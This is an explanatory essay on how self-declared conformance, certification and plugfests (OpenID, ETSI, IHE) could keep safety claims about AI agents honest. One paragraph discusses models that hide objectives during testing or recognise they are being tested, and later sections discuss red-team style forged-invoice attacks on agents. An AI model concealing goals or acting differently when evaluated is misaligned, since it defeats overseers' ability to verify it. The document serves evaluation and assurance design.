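# Self-declared conformance and certification: how safety claims about AI agents could be kept honest

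## What a conformance claim is, and when a false one pays

A conformance claim is a statement that a product, service or organisation meets the written requirements of a standard. Makers of electrical appliances and network software have long made such claims. *Options for a Self-Certification Program at OASIS* (Durand, Durusau and colleagues, 2015), a white paper for a software-standards consortium, names Underwriters Laboratories, which dates from 1894, as one of the earliest bodies to check them. Developers of AI agents now make similar claims about safety. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. A safety claim is a public statement that an agent, or its developer, meets a stated safety requirement.

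Suppose a company sells other firms an AI agent that compares suppliers, places orders and pays invoices from their accounts. The company tells a prospective customer that the agent meets a safety standard that requires it to refuse fraudulent invoices and stay within a spending limit. The customer cannot check this claim because it has no access to the underlying model or the company's test records, and a month's trial would probably not reveal a false claim, since most invoices are genuine. In the standards trade, the customer is called a relying party because it acts on the claim and bears the losses if the claim is false.

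### Who checks, and what they check

The usual vocabulary for such checks comes from the 17000 series of standards, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly. The series uses "conformity" where software programmes tend to use "conformance". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which holds the definitions for the series, sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product does the checking. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as does a buyer, a consumer group or a regulator that protects consumers. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. For the purchasing agent, the three parties would be the company's own engineers, the customer's security team and an outside laboratory.

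Whether an assessment is first-party depends on who controls the assessor, not on who employs them. A consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is doing a first-party assessment, even if the company advertises the use of outside experts. The definition of a third party does not mention money, so an auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays can qualify. ISO/IEC treat impartiality, or freedom from bias and conflicts of interest, as separate from independence.

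Once a product has been checked, someone issues a statement that it meets the requirements. ISO and IEC call this statement a declaration when the supplier issues it and a certification when a third party does. They have no word for a buyer's statement. Self-certification falls between declaration and certification. It is a self-declaration made under a programme's rules, usually with a signature, a set of prescribed tests and an entry in a public register. Some programmes call this just "certification", as the OpenID Foundation's *What is Self-Certification* does for login software.

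Assessments also differ in their object. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keep apart three activities that sales material often runs together:

- Testing determines particular characteristics of a product by a set procedure. It produces evidence, and someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.
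- An audit examines records and other information against requirements. Its object is often an organisation's management system, meaning the way the organisation runs the relevant part of its business.
- Accreditation is a third party's formal finding that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent to do specified tasks.

A laboratory might test the purchasing agent on 500 forged invoices, an auditor might confirm that the company reviews each release before shipping it, and an accreditation body might approve the laboratory. Each of these statements could be true while the others were false.

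Somebody must also vouch for the accreditation body, which brings the chain back to self-declaration. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, though they also assess one another. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a firmer check for the most capable AI systems, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

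Current AI rules rely mostly on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and an independent third party in 30, with some overlap where a rule offers a choice. Independent assessors take part at certification and seldom during development.

### Three kinds of false claim

The simplest kind of false claim is a lie. A company says its agent passed the tests when the agent failed them or the company never ran them. The company knows the claim is false, and there is usually a record, or a suspicious lack of one, that would expose it.

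A claim can also be out of date if it was true of an earlier version but is false of the one on sale. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, points out that a claim can lapse without any obvious failure when, for example, the model is replaced, the tools change, or the system gets new tasks or users. All of these changes are routine for software agents. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds revised prompts to the list and argues that results for an earlier model do not carry over by default. It also notes that developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about the unchanged parts of a system, so a new release need not be evaluated from scratch.

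The developer may not know that its claim has lapsed, because many agents run on a model that another company operates and can change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the results of running the same test on OpenAI's GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, under the same dated version name. The measured effect averaged 1.176 on the researchers' scale in May and was zero in all eight June runs. The researchers concluded that the model had changed silently, but they inferred this from its behaviour, and a single case doesn't show how common such changes are.

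A product can become insecure without changing, because the threats to it change. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, gives the example of an ordinary network camera that conforms fully to the rules and whose firmware never changes. Once attackers have capable AI agents, the camera goes from secure to exploitable, but its certificate stays the same. The purchasing agent is exposed to new kinds of invoice fraud in the same way.

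The established remedy for outdated claims is surveillance, or checks on a product or supplier after approval. US rules for radio transmitters, for instance, require certifiers to obtain samples from suppliers or the market, check them again and report to the regulator every year. An annual cycle looks slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when any condition fails.

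The remaining kind of false claim is literally true but covers less than the buyer thinks. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord but may still be dangerous, because the standard doesn't cover the heating element. The AI counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that it sets no technical specification for individual AI systems. The purchasing company could earn that certificate honestly and still sell an agent that pays forged invoices.

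Wording can narrow a claim further. Durand and colleagues distinguish a statement of conformance from a statement of "proper testing", which means only that a product went through a recognised procedure correctly, whatever the result. A hurried buyer could easily read "tested against the standard" as "passed". Assessors can make a related mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, when they examine one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole system or company.

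Deception law prohibits misleading commercial claims. A leading example is section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, under which the FTC (1983) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. Because omissions count, a literally true claim about the cord can still break the law if it leaves reasonable buyers believing that the whole pot is safe.

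### Protocols and open-ended tasks

How easily anyone can expose a false claim depends a good deal on the standard. Fixed tests can settle most questions of conformance to a communications protocol, which is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Durand and colleagues describe the process in a white paper. The standard's writers turn each requirement into a test assertion, which states the expected output or behaviour under given conditions. Programmers then turn the assertions into test cases, each with a purpose, a pass-or-fail criterion, and a reference back to the requirement. A set of these cases, with the software to run them, makes up a conformance test suite. Two people who run the same suite on the same product should get the same answer. The suite can have gaps or mistakes, so Durand and colleagues recommend publishing the code.

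Some safety requirements for agents are nearly as easy to test. If the purchasing agent's payment software must block any transfer above $10,000 that lacks human approval, a tester can attempt such transfers. It is harder to test whether the agent refuses fraudulent invoices. The tester can write a thousand forgeries, but people who commit fraud will write different ones, and even a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is probably low on invoices similar to those in the test.

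Claims that something is absent from a model are even harder to verify. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) considers the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so the tests cannot distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu argue that agents make verification harder because small errors compound over long tasks, tools widen the range of possible actions, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A claim may well be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that an independent party cannot reproduce the check or that the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

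This argument about what evidence can show has a limited scope. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as robustness to specified inputs or limits on a particular capability. They also don't think that examining a model's internal workings can yet fill the gap. Agent standards should therefore not use the same word, "conformant", for a requirement about a spending limit and a requirement about hidden objectives, because a false claim about the spending limit is far easier to catch.

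### When a false claim pays

Let G be what a supplier gains from a false claim, compared with the best honest course open to it. G includes extra sales and also the cost of any safety work that the supplier skipped. Let p be the chance that someone detects the falsehood, and L the loss that then follows in fines, damages, cancelled contracts and reputation. The supplier collects G in either case and suffers L only with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pL. The false claim pays when

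G > p × L

and deterrence requires p to be greater than G divided by L.

Suppose the purchasing company expects a false safety claim to bring in $2 million (G), and expects to lose $5 million (L) if the truth comes out. The lie will lose money on average only if the chance of detection is above 40% (2/5). At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $500,000, so the company gains $1.5 million on average. To deter the lie at that rate of detection, L would have to exceed $20 million. If L were smaller than G, say a fine of $1 million and nothing else, the lie would be profitable even if detection were certain.

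According to the FTC, sellers have little incentive to misrepresent a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because they want buyers to come back. Buyers of such a product notice a false claim almost automatically, and the seller gains little from deceiving any one of them. An agent's safety is close to the opposite case. A customer might use the purchasing agent for a year without receiving the invoice that would expose a false safety claim.

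Programme designers can change each of the three quantities. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration generally suitable where the consequences of nonconformity are low, where suitable penalties exist, or where bad products can be removed from the market. Penalties raise L, and quick removal limits G, but neither has much effect unless somebody finds the fault. Durand and colleagues expect the benefits and cost of certification to tempt some suppliers into fraud. They rate unsupervised self-certification as having "little value" and hold that measures to detect fraud become stronger at each step up from it. However, honest suppliers also have to pay for supervision.

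The formula leaves out time. If the $5 million loss comes three years after the gain, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the loss is worth only about $3.8 million when it decides whether to make the claim. The required chance of detection then rises from 40% to about 53%, and it rises further if the claim brings in extra sales during those three years.

This comparison doesn't cover honest error. A company that believes its outdated claim isn't weighing G against anything, so a higher penalty helps only to the extent that it makes the company check more often. A high enough penalty may lead careful suppliers to make no claims at all, which would leave buyers with less information. The comparison also leaves out the customer's losses, except where a court or a contract makes them part of L.

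A supplier's loss, L, cannot exceed its assets. A start-up that has already spent the $2 million its false claim brought in, and has $1 million in assets, can lose only $1 million, whatever penalty the law sets. Even certain detection would not deter such a firm, and a penalty after the fact deters it less than a check before the sale.

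## OpenID: self-certification with published test results

OpenID Connect is a protocol that lets a person sign in to a website or app with an account at another company, such as Google or Microsoft. That company, the OpenID provider, checks who the person is and sends the website or app a signed message with the result.

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards body, maintains the protocol and has run a self-certification programme for it since 2015. The Foundation publishes each supplier's signed declaration with the test logs. Fixed tests suit protocols well, so this programme is close to the best case for self-certification.

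### One certification from start to finish

The OpenID Foundation's *Submission of Results for OP Certification* contains a worked example with an imaginary company, ProseWare, and its login server, Humongous Identity. ("OP" stands for OpenID provider.)

ProseWare starts by choosing a conformance profile, a named part of the standard that a product can meet on its own. The OpenID Foundation began with five profiles for providers. The Basic profile covers the ordinary sign-in exchange, and the Dynamic profile adds a way for new apps to register with the provider automatically. Each certification applies to one deployment of the software, so a server at a different address needs its own.

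ProseWare's engineers then run the conformance test suite against their server. The suite acts as a website logging a user in, sends requests and checks the replies. Aloaha's *OpenID Connect Basic OP* (2026) reports that the software supplier ran the 35 tests of the Basic profile in July 2026, which made 2,084 separate checks, and had no failures or warnings. A product must pass every test in its profile, although the Foundation accepts results with warnings. Aloaha had not yet certified its product, and it warns readers that a clean test run does not amount to certification.

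In the example, once the server passes, Harry Q. Bovik, a senior computer scientist at ProseWare, signs a form called the Certification of Conformance. The form gives the product's version number, the profile, the date of the tests and the version of the test suite. If a service has no version numbers, the supplier can write something like "June 2021 Release", but the Foundation sends back any form that leaves the field empty. The signatory must be an authorised person who works for the supplier. An outside consultant may not sign, but the instructions don't forbid one from running the tests.

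ProseWare also pays a fee. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Self-Certification Fee Schedule*, certifying a new deployment costs members $700 and non-members $3,500, and the fee covers all the OpenID Connect profiles the supplier adds that calendar year. Some open-source projects pay nothing.

The test suite bundles the signed form and the logs into a single file, which ProseWare sends to the Foundation. Staff check that the package is complete and may ask questions. The Foundation does not mention rerunning the tests. It then adds the product to its public register and publishes the full logs. These can contain passwords and private keys from the test set-up, so the Foundation recommends that suppliers revoke them first.

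The whole process can be quick for a product that already works. ForgeRock's *Certification of Conformance To Open Banking OpenID Security Profile* (2018), the identity-software company's declaration for the UK's open banking scheme, lists the same date for the tests and the signature.

### From six companies to digital wallets

The OpenID Foundation (2015) launched the programme in April 2015 with certifications by Google, Microsoft, PayPal, Ping Identity, ForgeRock and the Nomura Research Institute. *Building on What's Built*, by the Foundation's director, Thibeau (2015), reported that these six had certified eight products for a total of 21 profiles, and that by November the figures had risen to 14 organisations and individuals, 16 products and 48 profiles. The newcomers included Deutsche Telekom and several programmers who had written open-source login software on their own.

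At first, only members of the Foundation could certify. The programme opened to non-members in January 2016 and opened fully to websites and apps that accept logins in August 2017. The Foundation later added FAPI, a stricter security profile for financial services. The Foundation's *All OpenID Certified Implementations* now has separate registers for schemes in the UK, Australia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

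Biometric Update's *OpenID to allow accredited labs to offer their conformance tests* put the total at more than 4,000 implementations in autumn 2025, and the OpenID Foundation's *Leading organisations join OIDF independent conformance test program* (2026) put it at more than 4,500 by March 2026. The Foundation does not break down the figure, but its register of ordinary login providers, *Certified OpenID Providers & Profiles*, has only about 175 entries, each for at most seven profiles. Even if the Foundation counted every profile separately, that register would account for at most about 1,200 certifications. Most of the rest probably come from the financial schemes, some of which require certification.

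The newest test suites are for digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold electronic versions of documents such as a driving licence. The OpenID4VCI protocol covers putting a document into the wallet, and OpenID4VP covers showing it to somebody. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Credential self-certification to launch Feb 2026* (2025) gave February 26 as the launch date, but its *OpenID4VP and OpenID4VCI conformance tests are complete and open for self-certification* (2026) announced the finished suites on August 7, more than five months later. Burt's *OpenID unveils first digital ID providers certified for VP, VCI interoperability* (2026) reported in late September that Hopae, Lissi, Meeco and Scytales were among the first companies to certify.

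### What keeps the claim honest

The most useful safeguard is probably that other people can repeat the test, which raises p, the chance of detection. The Foundation developed the test suite with Umeå University in Sweden and some EU funding. The suite is open source, so anyone can inspect its code and run it for free. A bank that has installed a certified login server doesn't have to trust the supplier's log, because its own staff can run the same tests on the copy it bought.

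Ordinary use exposes some failures without a test. If a server formats its messages wrongly, other companies' apps can't log people in, and their engineers will complain. Security failures are harder to spot, because a server that doesn't check a signature still works with every honest app. Nobody may notice until an attacker sends a forged message. Good suites therefore include negative tests, which send the product something invalid and check that it refuses. The wallet suites include both positive and negative tests.

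The published logs are a second safeguard. The slide deck *OpenID Certification* (self-issued.info, 2019) gives two reasons to trust results that suppliers produce themselves: the logs are open to public scrutiny, and each supplier stakes its reputation on a public declaration. The logs are also harder to fake than a bare statement. The declaration must name the Foundation's hosted copy of the suite, so the record of a certified run should originate on the Foundation's machine, not the supplier's. The Foundation has published no figures on how often outsiders read the logs. Few customers would know what to look for, but a competitor's engineers would, and they have a motive to check.

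The signed declaration ties the claim to a named person, a product version and a date. If the claim is false, the supplier will find it hard to blame an overenthusiastic salesperson. The OpenID Foundation warns suppliers that an inaccurate certification may make them liable for damages to people who rely on it, and may break laws against deceptive business practices. The supplier makes its declaration to the general public as well as to the Foundation, which should help a customer who wants to sue. But the Foundation cites no case in which a customer has sued, and a customer would normally have to prove that the false claim caused its loss.

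The OpenID Foundation itself is cautious about how far a self-certification can be relied on. It says the result depends only partly on the supplier's trustworthiness, "discounted, perhaps, by the self-interest involved".

### Sanctions and the record so far

The OpenID Foundation's formal powers come mainly from owning the certification mark "OpenID Certified". Its *Trademark Usage Policy* (2026), in its current form since June 4, allows a supplier to use the mark only for the deployment it certified and only while the certification remains in the public register. The supplier must remove the mark from its website if the certification stops being accurate, or if the supplier breaks the programme's terms or shuts the deployment down.

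If a supplier breaks these rules, the Foundation can sue for trademark infringement or breach of contract. It can also refer the case to the FTC as a possible breach of section 5, which the FTC has used against false self-certifications under privacy programmes. The policy sets no fines, so the consequences of a false claim depend on the courts, the FTC and customers.

The Foundation may also audit a supplier's use of the mark, though not the software itself. Displaying the mark on a product that no longer conforms breaks the rules, so an audit could in principle lead to questions about the product. But the policy contains no schedule of audits and no procedure for retesting.

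Suppliers can avoid most of this by not using the certification mark. The OpenID Foundation allows anyone to claim that a product complies with its specifications, without a test or a fee, as long as the supplier makes clear that the claim is its own. Buyers may therefore see two similar claims, only one of which is backed by a signed declaration and public logs.

No withdrawal, referral to the FTC or false certification appears in the Foundation's policies, announcements or provider register. This is weak evidence that false claims are rare. Suppliers may have little reason to cheat, since the suite is free and a false certification would mainly save them the cost of fixing the faults that the tests found. They may also correct mistakes quietly after a complaint, or nobody may be checking. The register can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it has no column for withdrawn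 certifications and a removed entry would leave no trace.

### What the supplier still controls

The suite tests whatever software answers at the address the supplier provides. A dishonest supplier could prepare a version that behaves perfectly for the test and sell a different one, so the log would be genuine even though the claim about the product was false. A customer could discover the difference by rerunning the tests on the delivered product, but not by reading the published log.

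Suppliers have even more control when they certify a relying party (RP), OpenID's term for a website or app that accepts logins. In one test, the suite sends the app a message with the wrong sender, which the app should reject. The suite can't detect whether the app did so from the outside. In *Submission of Certification Results for OpenID Connect RPs*, the OpenID Foundation therefore asks the supplier for its own log files or screenshots of each test. Anyone can edit these, so they are much weaker evidence than a record made by the Foundation's machine.

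Outsiders also see mainly the successes. The OpenID Foundation's *Certification Conformance Testing Disclosure and Reporting Policy* keeps a supplier's identity and progress confidential until the Foundation accepts the certification. The Foundation's FAQ is less clear, and a reader could take it to mean that data from every OpenID Connect test run is public. A good argument for confidentiality is that engineers test early and often if failure has no consequences for them. The Foundation's staff also use the defects they see to write new tests, without naming the products.

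Hiding failed test runs does little harm in protocol testing. A login server generally gives the same answer to the same message, so a supplier that fails has to fix the fault before it can pass. AI agents often behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent passes a whole safety suite in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, a developer who tries ten times in private has about an 89% chance of getting at least one clean log (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A programme for agents that copied OpenID's rules would also have to publish every attempt or fix the number of attempts in advance.

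Certifications don't expire. Each has a date, and the OpenID Foundation leaves readers to judge how much weight to give an old one. The provider register still includes Salesforce's "Summer 2015 Release". Red Hat has certified versions 2.3.0 and 18.0.0 of its Keycloak login software, but the register lists none in between. The Japanese company OGIS-RI has certified seven successive versions of one product. Another entry is for "go-oidc >= 0.11.0", which means version 0.11.0 and every later one, including those written after the tests.

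Suppliers that certified years ago may not have passed the tests that the Foundation has added since. ForgeRock used version 1.1.7 of the UK scheme's suite in 2018, while Aloaha used version 5.2.0 of the Foundation's suite in 2026.

The main protection against outdated claims is a promise by the supplier. In its 2018 declaration, ForgeRock promised to correct the product or revoke the certification if later changes, tests or other information showed that the product no longer conformed. This duty applies only once the supplier has some sign of a problem. ForgeRock did not promise to retest each new version, and the declaration sets no deadline for a correction. A supplier that never checks its product could therefore keep the promise and still have a false claim in the register.

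That gap may be tolerable for login software, because new versions often don't change the protocol code. It would be much harder to accept for agents, because they change so often.

### Brazil makes certification compulsory

Brazil relies on the programme more than most countries do. Its open banking scheme lets customers share their account data with other financial firms, so many banks and apps must connect securely. The OpenID Foundation announced in *Certification* that it had built FAPI tests for the scheme, along with tests of how an app registers with a bank. The Foundation says certification was voluntary at first and later became a condition of taking part in the scheme.

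Making self-certification compulsory strengthens both the incentive to be honest and the incentive to cheat. A bank that loses its certification may lose access to the scheme, which would hurt it far more than an awkward entry in a register. But a false certification also becomes more valuable, because a firm that can't pass honestly has no other way in. Compulsory self-certification therefore needs better checks than the voluntary kind, but it still relies on the signature of the firm's own employee.

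On request, the OpenID Foundation will tell the body in charge of a regulated scheme how many firms are testing, how many tests they have run, and how many they have passed and failed. It gives results for a named firm only if that firm consents, and a firm that refuses can still certify. A regulator can therefore see that a sector is struggling but not which banks are responsible, unless the regulator itself requires them to consent.

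Brazil also does far more testing than one-off certification would need. In a statement published by the OpenID Foundation, Ralph Bragg, co-founder of the testing company Raidiam, said that nearly half a billion tests were run for Open Finance Brazil in 2025. Raidiam extended the Foundation's methods to test many more functions. The figure comes from a company that sells this service, and it doesn't measure how many false claims the tests caught.

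The Foundation is now adding outside testers for governments and schemes that want them. In March 2026 it named five that had signed a memorandum of understanding for a programme of independent testing: BixeLab, Fime, Raidiam, TrustID Solutions and the FIDO Alliance, a standards body whose own certification programme includes tests that suppliers run themselves. The Foundation planned to launch the programme in the second quarter of 2026, and self-certification will continue alongside it. Biometric Update reported that the demand came from partners who expected accredited testing to help them meet local regulations. Outside testing would address several of the weaknesses above, particularly the supplier's control over which software the suite tests, but it would not by itself make an old certification current.

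### When the standard is wrong

A product can honestly pass every test and still be insecure if the standard is flawed. In early 2025 the Foundation disclosed such a flaw in a method that apps use to prove their identity to a provider. The app uses its private key to sign a short message naming the provider that should receive it. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart found that a malicious provider could trick an app into naming an honest provider instead, then forward the signed message to that provider and pose as the app.

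The attack worked against software that followed the specifications, because they were not precise enough about how an app should name the recipient. A clean test log was therefore no evidence that software was safe from this attack. Suppliers could remove the weakness only after the Foundation tightened the requirements.

Detailed certifications do help once a flaw of this kind is disclosed. Several FAPI profiles specify how the app proves its identity, so a customer can look up which products their suppliers certified with the affected method. The customer would still need to ask each supplier whether it had installed a fix, since a certification from before the disclosure stays in the register and doesn't expire.

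## Plugfests: competitors test each other's products in private

At a plugfest, suppliers connect their products to competitors' products to find out whether they work together, usually with the competitors' engineers in the same room. An OpenID supplier, by contrast, can test alone because the Foundation's software acts as the other side of the exchange.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has run such events since 1999 under the trade name Plugtests. It holds about eight a year, most lasting five days. ETSI invites anything from early prototypes to finished products, according to its *Testing and interoperability*.

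### How an ETSI event runs

In May 2026, ETSI held its tenth plugfest for mission-critical communications. These are the push-to-talk calls, data and video that police, fire services and railways send over 4G and 5G networks. ETSI (2026) counted 243 participants, some of them remote. Twenty-two organisations, including Airbus, Motorola Solutions and Samsung, provided servers, and 17 provided client software.

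The suppliers began connecting their laboratories to ETSI's in March. In early May they ran a week of trial tests, which ETSI left out of the final figures. At the main event, ETSI's software partly randomised the pairings from Tuesday to Thursday, and suppliers arranged their own on Monday and Friday. Each server had to be tested with at least two different clients.

A session lasted two hours. The engineers opened a shared test plan that described the equipment, steps and checks for each test. They carried out the steps together and recorded "OK" if every check succeeded, "NOK" if at least one failed, or "NA" if one of the products lacked the feature. ETSI treated a session's report as valid only if every company that had entered results approved it.

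Because of this rule, a supplier can't record a false pass without its competitor's agreement. Two suppliers could still agree on a generous result, but they would gain little, since nobody outside the session sees the details.

The tests also expose faults in the standards. ETSI listed nine after the May event, including a clause that didn't specify what should happen when a client receives instructions for reporting its location.

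### Connectathons for health records

IHE, an international initiative to help health-record systems exchange data, runs a stricter kind of plugfest called a Connectathon. Under the rules in IHE Europe's *IHE Connectathon FAQ*, a supplier must usually pass each test with three partners, all from other companies. Both sides have to complete every step. If the test fails, neither gets credit, even when one of them is clearly at fault. They may repair their software on the spot and try again, or find other partners.

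Volunteer monitors, none of whom work for suppliers, check the results by visiting the tables or reading the logs. Each evening, the event's managers review the day's tests and award the grades.

IHE Europe considers these paired tests better proof that systems will work together in the field than a run against a test tool. Faults are also easier to fix at a Connectathon than at a customer's site, where, according to IHE's *Connectathon Principle*, time is short, debugging tools are few and the programmer may have written the code years earlier. A Connectathon also puts no real patients or their data at risk.

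### What a 92% success rate covers

Suppliers at the May event ran 356 tests over 112 sessions and passed 328 of them (92.1%). The pass rate was 95.5% at a railway event (ETSI, November 2025) and 88% at a data-sharing event (ETSI, July 2025).

These rates probably overstate how often two products will work together the first time a customer connects them. The suppliers had already spent weeks finding and fixing problems, which ETSI gives as one reason for the high rate in May. They also chose which tests to run in each session, and tests of features that one side lacked don't count as failures.

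The published results also include runs for only 63 of the 466 test cases in ETSI's test specification. The report's summary lists connections between different suppliers' servers as a focus of the event, but the results contain no runs for any of the five set-ups that linked two servers. ETSI found that two hours was generally too short for a full test and that several suppliers had arrived with badly configured equipment.

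The public can see results for each test but not for each product. For instance, the report lists 7 failures in 37 runs of one test but does not identify the companies whose products were involved.

Connectathon figures need similar care. IHE Europe reported that 48 suppliers brought 52 systems to its 2025 event and made 2,081 test runs, of which monitors verified 1,663, or 80%. The other 418 were not necessarily failures, since they may include runs that suppliers abandoned or that monitors hadn't checked when the event closed.

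### What participants may say afterwards

Plugfest organisers have long tried to keep test results away from sales staff. The SIPit events, which test internet telephony, began in April 1999 at Columbia University with 16 organisations and 36 people. Columbia University's *SIP Interoperability Test Event FAQ* describes a system of mutual trust. Participants signed no confidentiality agreement, but the organisers expected them not to reveal the bugs they saw. The organisers also barred journalists and sales staff. Companies could name the products they had tested and describe the event in general terms.

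The rules later became more explicit. By 2009, participants had to agree not to disclose or comment on the results or the operation of any supplier's equipment, according to JPNIC, the event's Japanese co-host. For the 2021 event, SIP Forum's *Upcoming SIPit Events* promised fully anonymous results and "no winners, losers, or black-eyes". It told companies to write press releases only about their own participation, or to issue them jointly.

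Other organisers use contracts. ETSI admits people only after their organisation has signed a non-disclosure agreement. SNIA, a trade association for data storage, required participants in its September 2026 plugfest to sign an agreement not to tell outsiders about any participant's problems, and to use what they learned only for testing. The duty ends a year after the event and doesn't cover information that is already public or that a company developed independently.

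Suppliers accept these terms because an engineer who connects unfinished software to a competitor's product reveals the software's faults to that competitor, whose sales staff could use them. In the earlier formula, confidentiality keeps L, the loss that follows detection, close to zero for anything that goes wrong at the event. This helps suppliers find and repair honest mistakes, but it does not punish a supplier that afterwards leaves the fault in place and advertises a working product.

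Buyers and regulators can see a little more of a plugfest than the general public can. Thirteen organisations observed the May event, including the UK Home Office, Deutsche Bahn and FirstNet, the US public-safety network. ETSI's *10th MCX Plugtests* invited observers to help choose what to test and to look at the statistics, but only the suppliers in each session received its detailed results.

ETSI certified no products or suppliers at the event, so buyers have no official claim to check, and suppliers publish their own. TASSTA, a German company that entered a server, announced that it "confirms MCX interoperability" and told customers that the programme was an independent check that its product works as intended. ETSI had given TASSTA a "Recognition of Participation". Caltta, another participant, reported in The Critical Communications Review (2026) that it had successfully completed a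 comprehensive series of tests.

Readers can't find out how many tests either company's product passed, or with whom, though nothing suggests that either product failed. A supplier with poor results could publish much the same announcement. The competitors that tested with it would know about the poor results, but they have signed the non-disclosure agreement.

IHE deals with this problem by publishing only the passes. Its database lists the profiles (sets of requirements for a particular use) that each company tested successfully and the role its system played in each. The database doesn't identify the product or version, so a buyer can't tell whether the software on sale is what passed. IHE's *Connectathon Results* tells suppliers to say that they have "completed Connectathon testing" of named profiles and not to use words such as "certification" or "validation". Companies that break the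 spirit of these rules risk removal from the official list of participants.

Testing and certification have become harder to tell apart since IHE began issuing seals for passes. FORTH-ICS (2025), a Greek research institute, announced in September 2025 that it had received eight new seals, for a total of 23, and called its earlier passes "previously certified profiles".

### Why competitors catch some false claims and miss others

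Suppose a company falsely claims that its radio server works with other suppliers' clients. A police force buys the server, connects another company's clients, and the calls fail. The client supplier hears about it at once, because the police are as likely to blame the client as the server. The supplier has engineers, a copy of the standard and a strong incentive to prove that its client isn't at fault. No confidentiality agreement covers what happens at a customer's site, so the chance of detection, p, is high even if everyone kept quiet after the plugfest.

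This mechanism has limits even for ordinary protocols. It works only for features that somebody uses and combinations of products that somebody buys. If two suppliers misread the standard in the same way, their products will connect without trouble. A security fault can also go unnoticed, as with the login server that never checks signatures.

Interoperability tests don't cover most safety claims about agents. For example, a seller's agent made by a competitor might send the purchasing agent from the first section a forged invoice in the correct format. If the purchasing agent pays it and returns a correct receipt, every message follows the protocol, and an interoperability test would record a pass.

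The competitor also has little reason to complain, because the purchasing company's customer loses the money and the seller's side receives it. A competitor might want to use the failure in its advertising, but it would first have to know that the invoice was forged.

Interoperability testing could reward the less careful product. An agent that accepts every request will complete more tests than one that stops to ask for human approval, and a refusal can look like a broken connection. A test plan can avoid this by including requests that the product must refuse, but somebody has to decide in advance which requests those are, which is hard for fraud.

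Some unsafe behaviour does hurt competitors. If a hijacked agent floods a competitor's service with orders that the agent's owner later disputes, the competitor will notice and want it to stop. Competitors are therefore most likely to detect unsafe behaviour that harms them.

### Tests of agent protocols

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains how the two best-known agent protocols differ. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and A2A connects independent agents to one another. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that they include direct competitors, so the conditions for a plugfest exist. But the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Global 2026 Events Program* describes conferences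 and developer summits, not test events.

The OpenID Foundation has come closer, with an interoperability event on MCP security planned for a Gartner conference on identity and access management in December 2026. According to the Foundation's *Call for participation demonstrate MCP-based AI agent security with open identity standards*, participants would test that only authorised agents can reach a company's resources and that an agent in one organisation can use MCP servers in another. The Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) attributes the demand to companies' worries about which agents are running on their systems, and to the fact that the tools that control software on employees' desktops don't reach agents in the cloud.

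Access control is a security property that suits a paired test well, because a server that admits an unauthorised agent has plainly failed. But the two scenarios, like conformance suites for agent protocols, don't cover what an agent does after it is admitted, so a purchasing agent with valid credentials could pass both and then pay the forged invoice.

### What a joint adversarial test would need

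Competing developers could instead attack one another's agents. They have the skill to do it, and each has a motive to find faults in the others' products. Some plugfest rules would also work for such an event, but others would have to change.

ETSI's method of recording results would be among the first things the organiser had to replace. Two companies can agree on the result of an interoperability test because both want a pass, but in an adversarial test one wants the attack to succeed and the other wants it to fail. The organiser would need neutral monitors, as IHE has, and a test environment that keeps its own record. For purchasing agents, this could be a dummy bank whose ledger lists every payment. The test should also include plenty of genuine invoices, because otherwise an agent that refused to pay anything would get a perfect score.

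Two developers that expect to test each other every year could also quietly agree to use weak attacks. Random pairings would make such a deal harder to arrange, and the monitors could add their own attacks.

Testers would need to try each type of forgery many times. If a forgery fools an agent in 5% of independent attempts, 20 attempts have about a 36% chance of missing the weakness (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. At one attempt a minute, testing one type of forgery would take about half of a two-hour ETSI session.

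Fixes made during a plugfest would also need to be retested differently for agents. When a radio server formats a message wrongly, engineers can correct the code and run the same test again. If an agent pays a forged invoice, its developer could block that forgery within minutes but leave the agent vulnerable to others. The retest should therefore use new attacks, preferably from a different team.

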